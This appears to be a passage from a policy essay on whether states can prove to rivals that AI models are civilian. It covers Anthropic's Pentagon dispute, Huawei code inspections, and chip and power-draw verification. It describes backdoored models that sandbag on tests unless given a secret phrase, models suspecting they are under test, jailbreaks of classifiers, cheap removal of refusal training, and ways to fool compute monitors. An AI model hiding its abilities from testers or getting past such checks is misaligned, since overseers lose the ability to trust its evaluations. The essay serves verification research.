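Even if the Pentagon had accepted the limits, they would have given a foreign rival only narrow assurance. The rule on surveillance protected only Americans, and a military that uses a model for cyber attacks is not using it for civilian purposes. The limits were also purely contractual. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

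### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March, in different courts because they rested on different laws. The courts disagreed.

On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after delivery, and accepted that the model was no riskier than any other AI system whose workings nobody fully understands. Judge Lin also noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

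On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory influence it through updates. The majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems. In April the court had already refused to suspend the designation, and was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

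On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The designation stands for now. On 20 November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

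Michael also said that Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, but in Judge Lin's account, Anthropic was insisting on only two limits by the end of the negotiations. Michael may have been describing earlier terms or reading the remaining limits broadly. A foreign government would find it difficult to learn what an American usage policy covers when the parties themselves describe it differently.

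Even if Anthropic won completely, its terms would not amount to a promise by the United States. Judge Lin stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier, and Hegseth told Anthropic that many others had never raised its concerns. An American company can withhold its own model from some military uses, but it cannot prevent the government from buying a similar one.

To guarantee how an army uses its model, a company would need some way to watch that use or stop it. The Pentagon and the appeals court treated even a theoretical ability to influence Claude as a security risk. Other buyers also want independence from their suppliers. When Poland bought Palantir's Maven software in November 2026, its defence minister promised that Poland would hold "all the keys", according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. A company that keeps more control can better vouch for how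 customers use its model, but armies will be less willing to buy from it.

### Claude, Maven and the Iran war

Maven is software that helps commanders analyse a battlefield and identify targets. It grew out of a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, and both the American military and NATO's operational command use it. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war that began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic.

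Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, says the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in Iran even after the negotiations had collapsed. The Pentagon could do so because the government had required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report that relies on Al Jazeera, says the American military had also used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

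Nobody has publicly established what Claude did within Maven. The question matters most for a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. In Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026) reports that Amodei said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

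Amodei's answer is consistent with Judge Lin's finding that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used its model. It also means a foreign government would learn little by asking the developer. The operator of a nuclear plant knows where the uranium is and could tell an inspector. In this case, only the military and its contractors might have records of how the model was used, and these would probably reveal American targets and methods along with Claude's role.

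*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that Google, OpenAI and xAI received Pentagon awards in 2025 similar to Anthropic's, also worth up to $200 million each. An award does not show that a company's model chooses targets, since armies also use AI for paperwork and logistics. But a Chinese official who applied American reasoning about fusion would have grounds for treating all four companies as military suppliers.

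### Does an open dispute tell a rival anything?

A public dispute can still be informative, even if it leaves the state free to do what it wants. Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks there is an 80 percent chance that American AI companies act for the government. If they do, a public court battle like Anthropic's has perhaps a 2 percent chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance might be 20 percent. After seeing the dispute, the analyst should lower the 80 percent estimate to about 29 percent.

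The same events may make the government look slightly worse. Suppose the analyst starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the Pentagon plans to use fully autonomous weapons. If it has such plans, the chance that it would reject Anthropic's limit is perhaps 90 percent. If it doesn't, the chance might still be 60 percent, because it would want to avoid giving suppliers a veto. The rejection then raises the analyst's estimate that the Pentagon has such plans from 50 to 60 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why evidence that a company is independent need not reassure anyone about its government.

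Anthropic's stand also resembles a costly signal, because a company that cared only about government business would have given in. The company says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars, although no court has confirmed that figure. A skeptic could reply that a reputation for principle is good for business. The dispute did not keep investors away when Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion. But the company could hardly have counted on that in February, when Hegseth was threatening to cut it off from every defence contractor.

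The lawsuit also produced evidence that diplomacy rarely does. Judge Lin's ruling draws on private emails between Amodei and Michael, the terms of the Pentagon's contract and the government's admissions. Each party had a motive to expose the other's false statements, so a foreign reader can trust the facts they agreed on more than either side's press releases. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. An American court case can show how the state deals with a company, but not what the military does with the model.

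Outsiders can learn much less from the absence of such disputes in China. Xi's treatment of prominent business leaders makes it dangerous for a company to refuse military work openly, which removes one of the few ways an honest company could distinguish itself. A company might still refuse quietly, but foreign governments would see the same silence from one that had agreed to everything.

American openness has a limit of its own, because policy can change faster than a rival can adjust to it. Patell and Guest model a rival that fears the United States will use advanced AI to gain overwhelming power, and has to decide whether to attack before that happens. Even if the current government is restrained, the rival must allow for a chance *p* that it will later become aggressive. The rival holds back only if

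*p* ≤ *c* / *V*

where *c* is the cost to it of attacking now and *V* is its loss if the United States later exploits its advantage. If that loss would be ten times the cost of attacking, the rival can tolerate only a 10 percent chance that American intentions will change. The Pentagon went from awarding a contract with Anthropic's limits in force to forbidding such limits in about six months, under the same president. A rival could reasonably conclude that the chance of a change is not small.

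### How Chinese military researchers read AlphaGo

Chinese analysts may not distinguish between American companies and the US government as carefully as these calculations assume. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, defeated the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind, which built it, was a London company owned by Google's parent, and the program had no military purpose.

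Xiao examined more than 11,000 Chinese military publications to find out how the army responded to AlphaGo's release. The study uses the synthetic control method, which estimates what would have happened without an event by combining comparison series that the event should not have affected. Publications on military AI rose significantly above that estimate after the release. Xiao compares the effect to the launch of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. In a passage that Patell and Guest quote, Xiao writes that Chinese military researchers consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power and treated private companies' capabilities as an extension of the state's.

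This inference was partly reasonable. A government can hire a company's engineers, buy its products or, in an emergency, compel it to help, so what the company can do is some evidence of what the state could do, though much weaker evidence of what the state intends. Xiao's evidence concerns how the researchers judged American capabilities. They could have believed DeepMind was entirely sincere about its civilian aims and still urged their own army to catch up.

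Xiao finished the dissertation a year before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, so it cannot show how Chinese analysts have interpreted the dispute. These analysts could take Anthropic's refusal as proof that American companies are more independent than they had thought, but they could also point out that the military reportedly kept using Claude in a war after the company refused the Pentagon's terms.

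## Why a general-purpose model is hard to certify as civilian

Even if a Chinese analyst believes that American AI companies are independent of the armed forces and want only civilian customers, the analyst still has to judge the product. A chemical plant can make a limited range of things, and inspectors know which to look for, but a general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and its users choose which. Brundage's essay *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* gives this as one of two reasons why it is so hard to show outsiders that an AI system is harmless. The other is that the evidence may reveal secrets.

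The statement "this model is civilian" combines five claims, and a rival would have to believe all of them:

1. The model lacks military abilities, or reliably withholds them.
2. The version that inspectors examined is the one in use.
3. Nobody has altered it since.
4. There is no other copy and no undisclosed model.
5. All this will stay true.

Fairly good evidence for each claim is not enough. If a rival is 90 percent sure of each of the five claims, and the claims are independent, it should be only 59 percent sure that all five are true. In the first section's example, a rival with a lot to lose needed to be 83 percent sure before it trusted a state. To be that sure of all five, it would have to be more than 96 percent sure of each. The claims are not independent, since a government that is honest about one is probably honest about the others, so a rival that is 90 percent sure of each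 should be somewhat more than 59 percent sure of all five.

### One skill, two uses

Training adjusts a model's weights until the model does its tasks well. The resulting file of numbers doesn't record what anyone intends to use the model for.

Businesses want most of the same skills from a model that armies want. A model that plans deliveries for a supermarket chain can plan supply convoys. One that counts cars in satellite photographs for a property investor can probably learn to count tanks. A programmer who asks a model to find a flaw in code may want to repair it or to break in through it, and the search is the same either way. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it said of its own customers that the same queries could be useful from a security professional or a biologist and dangerous from someone else.

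A general-purpose model can have abilities that its developer did not aim for. Anthropic tested its models on predicting how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Its strongest models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for this task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. A developer can therefore truthfully say that it never trained a model for weapons work, even if the model could help with it.

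Patell and Guest conclude that a developer who wanted to guarantee that a model has no dangerous abilities would have to deliberately remove or suppress them. Anthropic did something similar on a small scale with its November models, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). It limited gains in a few skills that could speed up AI development, such as writing efficient code for AI chips. In those areas, the models performed about as well as Opus 5.5, a less advanced model, and related skills such as general coding did not suffer.

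A developer can hold back a narrow skill, but it would be much harder to hold back everything an army might want, because civilian customers also pay for route planning, image analysis and finding bugs. Patell and Guest add that a model with no dangerous skills of its own could still speed up research in general. An army could then use a sensor or material developed with the model's help without using the model itself.

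### Why a failed test proves little

If a model writes a working attack on a computer system during a test, the inspectors know it can do so, but if it fails, they know only that it failed at those tasks with the instructions and tools they gave it.

Suppose a model fails all 1,000 attempts at the tasks inspectors give it. By a standard statistical rule, the inspectors can be 95 percent confident that its success rate on such tasks is below about 3 in 1,000. But an attacker might need only one success, and could still expect up to 30 in 10,000 attempts.

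A more skilled user may also find hidden abilities in a model that inspectors missed. Software testers face the same problem. Help Net Security reports a security firm's finding that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 discovered had escaped every other frontier model the firm tried. Anyone who had relied on those other models would have thought the code safer than it was. Inspectors also cannot know how good next year's methods for finding hidden abilities will be.

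A model may also behave differently under test than in normal use. Brundage mentions the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. A government could similarly train a model to do badly on weapons questions unless the user typed a secret phrase.

Even an honest developer faces a version of this problem. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A rival therefore has a reason to put less weight on tests that find nothing of concern, though the models' suspicion is not evidence that they hid any abilities.

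### Fable and Mythos: one model, two products

Anthropic sells two forms of the same underlying model, according to its announcement of 9 November, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations that work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

Fable's safeguards rely on classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for misuse. When a request concerns breaking into computer systems or most kinds of biology research, an older Claude model answers it instead. Anthropic said that more than 95 percent of sessions with the June version of Fable involved no such switch, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos.

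A foreign inspector who tested only Fable would mostly be measuring its classifiers. In Anthropic's tests of the June version, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 known software flaws in a company benchmark. These were different tests of different versions, but they show that a product's behaviour can differ greatly from what the model inside it can do.

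The classifiers seem to be good at stopping customers. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on the June version without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on almost any request. But the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thinks universal jailbreaks are probably impossible to prevent completely.

A rival government is worried about Anthropic and the state behind it, and Anthropic can change what its classifiers block whenever it likes. The classifiers in Fable 5.2 block about 55 percent fewer requests than those in Fable 5.1. The company says they are just as robust, so presumably they now block fewer harmless requests. An outsider can see that they block less but would find it hard to check why.

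The classifiers also aren't designed to distinguish soldiers from civilians. A military unit that defends computer networks could plausibly apply for Mythos, and Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5 to security specialists in collaboration with the US government. The classifiers' categories don't include planning a convoy or counting vehicles in a photograph.

### Is the inspected version the one in use?

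Brundage warns that a developer could deceive even thorough inspectors by choosing which model to show them.

A digital fingerprint solves part of this problem. A standard program can reduce a file of weights to a short code, and changing even one number in the file produces a different code. Comparing codes therefore shows whether two files are identical, and this check is more exact than any measurement at an enrichment plant.

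However, the weights are only part of a working product. Its behaviour also depends on the classifiers, the instructions the operator adds to each conversation, and the tools the model can use, such as a web browser or a drone's controls. If Fable and Mythos have identical weights, as Anthropic's description implies, they also have identical fingerprints. Inspectors could use the check to confirm that they had seen the right file, but not to determine which product was running.

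The host also has to prove that its computers are running the file with the right fingerprint. It could let the inspectors take away a copy of the weights and compare its answers with those of the running model, but then the inspectors would have the model. Inspections of other technologies rarely disclose so much. For example, an inspector who glimpses a centrifuge may learn something about its design but does not leave with a working copy.

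### What Britain learned from Huawei's code

Britain spent a decade on a similar problem. The government worried that equipment the Chinese company Huawei supplied for British phone and broadband networks might contain hidden functions. In November 2010 the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the British intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, later oversaw the work and had the final say on which products the staff examined. Each year the accountancy firm Ernst & Young checked that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

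The centre's staff could read Huawei's source code, the instructions its programmers had written. In 2018, its 38 staff completed evaluations of 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British phone companies.

Network equipment runs binary code, though, which a program called a compiler translates from the source code. Finding the source code harmless proves little if Huawei made the binary from something else. To check, the centre had to rebuild the product from the source code it had inspected and compare the result with the binary from China.

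The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes why this was so difficult. The computers on which Huawei built its software contained leftovers from earlier builds. Some of its tools were out of date and could turn the same source code into different binaries. Components with the same version number had different contents. Huawei managed a repeatable build of one broadband product, but no British operator could use that version in its network.

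By the end of 2019, nine years after the centre opened, its staff had matched eight builds, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). The NCSC doubted that this would last, because Huawei had done it as a special project and not as a normal part of its work. Meanwhile, Britain's four operators were using five versions of the same 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one.

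The board, which included a senior Huawei executive, agreed its conclusions unanimously. In both reports it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks. It said it could give even that only because the centre's work had made the defects fairly well understood. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) records Huawei's fixes for every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020, but no overall improvement in the quality of its software.

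None of this settled what Huawei or the Chinese government intended. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. The code alone could hardly have established that, because a deliberate weakness can look just like a careless one and would be hard to identify among several hundred careless ones. Part of the NCSC's reasoning, quoted in Express & Star's *Huawei risk can be mitigated, cyber security experts say* (2020), was that hiding functions in Huawei equipment was not the easiest or most effective way for China to mount a major cyber attack on British networks.

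In evidence published by the UK Parliament, the government said it knew more about Huawei than any other country did and had always considered the company a higher risk. Both statements can be true because a 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to help the state's intelligence work, and inspectors cannot tell from today's code what Huawei would do if Beijing ordered it to change the next update.

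The inspections did not decide the outcome either. In January 2020 Britain allowed Huawei a limited role in its networks. That July it banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered all Huawei equipment removed from its 5G networks by the end of 2027. The UK Government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* attributes the decision to new American sanctions. These restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology, and the NCSC feared that it could not give enough assurance about some of the resulting products. Ministers were also under pressure from Washington and from members of their own party.

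Huawei also took a risk. The centre normally reported flaws to the company and to British operators at the same time, but in 2019 it delayed giving Huawei the full details of a flaw serious enough to affect national security. For a while, an organisation overseen by a foreign intelligence agency knew more about a weakness in Huawei's products than Huawei did. The company presumably accepted this risk because it wanted to keep selling to Britain.

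An AI model would be easier to inspect than Huawei's software in one respect, because weights need no compiler and inspectors can compare two files directly. But they would understand much less of what they were inspecting. A specialist in Banbury could work out what a given line of Huawei's code did, while researchers can explain only parts of how a large model produces its answers. Huawei also wanted the British inspectors' approval, and the British government was prepared to continue the inspections for ten years.

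### How little work an alteration takes

A model refuses requests because it was trained to, or because a classifier blocks them. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without the classifier, and Patell and Guest note that the holder can also cheaply undo the training that makes the model refuse. A rival therefore needs evidence about the model that inspectors saw, and evidence that nobody has changed it since.

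The computing needed to adapt a model is small compared with the computing needed to create it. Engineers estimate both with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and the active ones are those it uses at any one moment, which may be a small fraction of the total. A token is a word or part of a word. For each token in the text, training takes about two operations per active parameter to process the token and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

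Suppose an army adapts a model with 100 billion active parameters by training it on 1 billion tokens of manuals, reports and old plans, about as much text as 7,500 books. The job takes

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²⁰ operations

The table compares this with a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold above which California's 2025 law on advanced AI treats a model as a frontier model. It assumes each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic for a good AI chip.

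| | Large training run | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| Share of the large run | 100 percent | 0.0006 percent |
| Time on one chip | About 8,000 years | 17 days |
| A practical arrangement | 30,000 chips for three months | 64 chips for six and a half hours |

Inspectors who watched only for large training runs would miss the adaptation. To catch it, they would have to lower their threshold by a factor of more than 100,000 and then examine a great many ordinary jobs at companies and universities. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so the whole adaptation uses no more computing than answering 3 billion tokens' worth of customers' questions, which a large commercial service does in well under an hour.

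The example is simplified. A model with many inactive parameters would need more chips just to hold it in memory. Training a model by trial and error on long, difficult tasks also takes more computing, because it has to attempt each task many times. But even if the army needed 100 times as much computing, the job would still use less than a thousandth of the computing in the large run.

An army often would not have to train anything. It could give the model its manuals and reports with each question, which would leave the weights and their fingerprint unchanged.

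An army that altered the weights could restore the original file before the inspectors came back. Enriched uranium can leave traces that a swab picks up years later, but a restored model is identical to the one the inspectors approved. Unless an outsider had been monitoring the host's computers, the only evidence of the change would be in the host's own records.

### Copies and undisclosed models

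A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. A 10-gigabit-a-second network connection can copy it in under three minutes. Copying a model with a trillion weights would take about half an hour.

An inventory can reveal that plutonium has been diverted because less of it remains, but it can't reveal that a model has been copied, because the original is still on the declared computers with the right fingerprint. The problem resembles that of the vial of bacteria in the biological example, except that the copied model is ready to use as soon as somebody has the chips to run it.

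People can also make an approximate copy of a model without its weights by distillation, which means training another model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic says others do this to Claude on an industrial scale and that the resulting models can have much of Claude's ability without its safeguards. The company reports that techniques it uses in Fable 5.2 cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent. Collecting the same amount as before would take roughly 10 to 100 times as many attempts, which is a serious obstacle for a company but perhaps not for a state. A government could therefore keep its promise and still be unable to vouch for a model that someone else derived from its country's technology.

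A model that the rival has never heard of is even harder to certify. Every model exists for a time before it is disclosed. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute and two other outside groups tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it. Patell and Guest think that ruling out a secret model might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the whole country, to show that no hidden data centre could have trained one. This tracking might reveal a large secret training run, but it would be much less likely to reveal a second copy of an existing model, because running a copy for a small group of users takes far fewer chips than training the model did.

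### Will it stay civilian?

Even a perfect inspection today would give rivals little assurance about next year. A restrained government may later turn aggressive. Patell and Guest describe a second risk, a power shift, in which AI makes a state so strong that the penalties that once restrained it no longer matter. The two risks can reinforce each other, since a government may become more ambitious as domination starts to look possible.

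Such doubts apply to any dual-use technology, but a state can convert a model to military use unusually quickly. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was designed to give its rivals a year's warning. In the example above, an army could adapt a civilian model overnight, so if it broke a promise not to, rivals would have almost no warning unless they could monitor it continuously.

Models also help develop later models, so a guarantee about this year's model would have to extend to its successors. Patell and Guest discuss a design in which a model helps build a new one only if the same guarantee will hold for the new one. They think this would be extremely hard to achieve, and dangerous if it worked. Developers want to be able to correct a model's goals if they turn out to be wrong, and this design would deliberately prevent that.

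### The traces that military systems leave

Using a model for military purposes also requires other things, which are often easier to observe than the model. Brundage thinks the problem is hard but "not obviously impossible", partly because AI depends on inputs that others can track. Much of the harm AI could do also involves physical equipment, such as weapons platforms or machines that make DNA. People still make the main decisions, and they respond to incentives.

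A system that helps choose targets, for example, needs live images from drones or satellites, links to a command network, data about the enemy's equipment, and soldiers who have practised with it. Armies leave evidence when they buy and install all this and train their soldiers to use it. Outsiders learned of the Chinese army's interest in AI from its tenders and of Norinco's vehicle from its public launch.

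Finding no traces of military use is stronger evidence when that use would be easy to detect. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a state has a large AI targeting network, and that its own intelligence services would notice such a network 80 percent of the time. If they find nothing, the rival should lower its estimate to about 17 percent. Suppose it also thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a military hacking unit is using a civilian model, which its services would notice only 10 percent of the time. If they find nothing, its estimate should fall only to about 47 percent. Hacking is hard to detect because it requires little more than computers and a network connection, and military planning may require even less. An army could also use a civilian model for either purpose with few changes.

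The traces may come too late to provide much warning, because the conversion is largely over by the time a rival photographs a unit training with new equipment. Rivals also learn more from the traces about the army than about the model, as with the reports of Claude's use within Maven.

Still, this evidence weakens Vaynman and Volpe's pessimistic forecast that AI will fall in the dead zone, where states cannot verify limits. The forecast fits a file of model weights much better than it fits the military forces that might use them. A rival can count armed drones and watch where they are based, but whether those drones choose their own targets depends on software, which an update could change overnight.

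## What could be shown to a rival instead of a civilian certificate

A state that cannot certify a model as civilian may still be able to prove something narrower. It could let a rival check how many AI chips it has and what they have computed, put up something valuable that it would lose if it broke its word, or accept rules about military conduct that outsiders can observe.

### What chips can reveal

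Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips for months, and a rival can inspect chips more easily than intentions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the American research organisation RAND, divides the inspectors' job into four parts. For declared computing, inspectors would confirm that each model came from the reported training run, then test whether the model, data and code meet the agreed rules. They would also confirm that the declared data centres did no other work and that the state has no hidden ones.

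Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, examine how states might verify several kinds of AI agreement, and deliberately make pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. An ideal scheme, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where the team works, would show that a state is following the rules while both sides keep their most important secrets. The INF Treaty came close to this for missiles. Inspectors measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that AI has no comparable measurement. The main candidates differ in what they would prove and what they would give away:

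| Evidence | What it could prove | What it could reveal | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A register of data centres and chips | How much computing power the state admits to | Where its computing industry is and how fast it could expand | Feasible now for large sites and new chips |
| Training records that inspectors partly rerun | That the declared run produced the declared model | Weights, data and code, unless the rerun takes place on computers that both sides guard | Needs those computers and better tests for forged records |
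| Chips that log their own work | Which model and code a chip ran | Little, unless someone has hidden a flaw in the chip | Basic versions are common, but not secure enough |
| Devices that intercept traffic between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Everything the chips exchange, if a device leaks | Needs new devices and methods of analysis |
| Power and current meters | Roughly how much work the chips did | The timing of a laboratory's experiments | Early tests |
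| Cryptographic proofs | That a particular model gave a particular answer | Almost nothing else | Too slow for large models |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around the equipment-based methods until research makes substantial progress.

Inspectors can audit a training run by repeating part of it. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, repeat the calculation from one saved file to the next, and check whether they get the same result. Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 50. Inspectors who repeat 60 intervals, or 6 percent of the original computation, have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one false interval. A forger might design data or code that passes such a check, and Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

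A successful rerun shows that the declared work took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. Power meters could help show whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) analyses a case that favours the inspectors, in which nobody can tamper with the meter and the declared work did run. The operator still controls the number formats, the clock speeds and the power the machine draws when idle, while inspectors see only the total. If the declared work draws 600 watts per chip at wasteful settings and 450 watts at efficient ones, an operator could declare the wasteful version, run the efficient one and have 150 watts per chip left for secret work.

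*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a finer measurement, the electric current flowing into a chip. The researchers recorded the current into an Nvidia H200 while it trained models, answered queries and did work unrelated to AI. They also hid periods of training inside work declared as answering queries, which is the right kind of test because a cheat would do the same. But one type of chip in a laboratory is much easier to check than a data centre whose owner can mix many kinds of work across thousands of chips.

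Cryptography could in principle let a state prove a specific claim about an AI system to a rival without disclosing anything else. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, lets the owner of a model show that it produced a given output without revealing the weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the proving time of existing systems at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. At 300 seconds each, a service that answers a million queries a day would need about 3,500 machines running continuously to produce the proofs.

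Anchuri and colleagues propose a less demanding method. The operator commits to a record of the calculation's intermediate steps, which it cannot later change, and then reveals a few steps that inspectors choose at random. The method relies on dissimilar models producing clearly different intermediate values, so it should catch an operator who substitutes a very different model. A slightly altered model is probably harder to detect, and it may be enough for military use.

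*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another approach, a device that records a digital fingerprint of all the data entering or leaving a data centre. Inspectors would hold only the fingerprints, but could require a trusted computer to check the data behind any of them. The device would make the results of secret work harder to take out of the data centre, but would not directly prevent the work itself.

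### Finding the chips that nobody declared

None of this equipment helps at a site the inspectors don't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the main proposals and concludes that finding hidden chips is the part most likely to fail. New chips are easier to track than existing ones because a few companies dominate their production. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that already exist worldwide, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres, which relies on public sources, covers only 15 percent of the total.

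Large sites are easy to spot because they need large cooling plants. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips, a common Nvidia model, draws about 10 megawatts. An automated search of satellite photographs found every data centre above that size in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment with the time each site would need for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, at the chip speed assumed in the previous section.

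| Hidden chips | How easy the site is to find | Time for a large training run |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal, but not impossible | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable, unless the owner hides it deliberately | 290 days |
| 1,000 | Its cooling resembles that of a hospital or hotel | 8 years |
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 79 years |

The 10,000-chip boundary rests on a single study using public data, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better. The boundary will also move as chips and training methods improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues for tracking chips instead of data centres, partly because some 500 data centres already exceed 10 megawatts and the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, the same secret work will need a tenth of the power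 in five years. Better training methods also reduce the number of chips needed, which is one reason to consider limiting research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such limits.

The container in the last row could never train a leading model, but it could carry out the military adaptation described in the previous section in about four hours. Of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has the lowest monitoring threshold, at 10²² training operations. The adaptation needs about a seventeenth of that. The draft agreement would also let members demand inspections anywhere, but no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever used the same right under that treaty.

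Counting chips is a better check on secret training than on military use of an existing model. Baker and colleagues list limits on military models among the rules states might verify, but add that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes.

### Why 90 percent coverage is not 90 percent assurance

Suppose a country has 1 million AI chips and inspectors watch 900,000 of them closely enough to detect any forbidden training. A government that wants to cheat will use the 100,000 unwatched chips. If foreign intelligence has a 10 percent chance of noticing the work there, the overall chance of detection is 10 percent. Inspectors would have a 90 percent chance of catching the government only if it chose a site at random.

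A clean inspection reassures a rival much more when inspectors are likely to catch cheating. In the first section's example, a clean result raises a rival's confidence in a state's peaceful aims from 50 to 91 percent if inspectors catch 90 percent of cheats, but only to 53 percent if they catch 10 percent. Baker and colleagues write that the whole system generally detects cheating only as well as its weakest part does, except when a cheat spreads small violations across several places.

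Wider inspection coverage still gives spies more time to find a secret training run. With 100,000 unwatched chips, the large training run takes a month. If inspectors extend their coverage to 99 percent, only 10,000 chips remain unwatched and the run takes most of a year.

A rival can also look for the hidden site in several ways at once. Suppose informants, interviews with staff and intelligence work each have a 40 percent chance of exposing it. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78 percent. If all three depend on the same few frightened employees, that chance is closer to 40 percent.

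Brundage would reward informants through a global system similar to the one the US Securities and Exchange Commission uses to pay people who report financial fraud. A reward might go to someone who revealed a secret data centre full of black-market chips, or who reported that a developer had shown its auditors the wrong model. Such a system needs little new technology, but it has to discourage false reports, keep trade secrets from spreading and protect informants.

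Rewards for informants would work better against large projects. If 200 people know about a secret training run and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one of them will. If ten people in a military unit know about an adapted model, the chance is about 10 percent. Loyalty or fear could lower both figures, particularly in a country that punishes informants severely.

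### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

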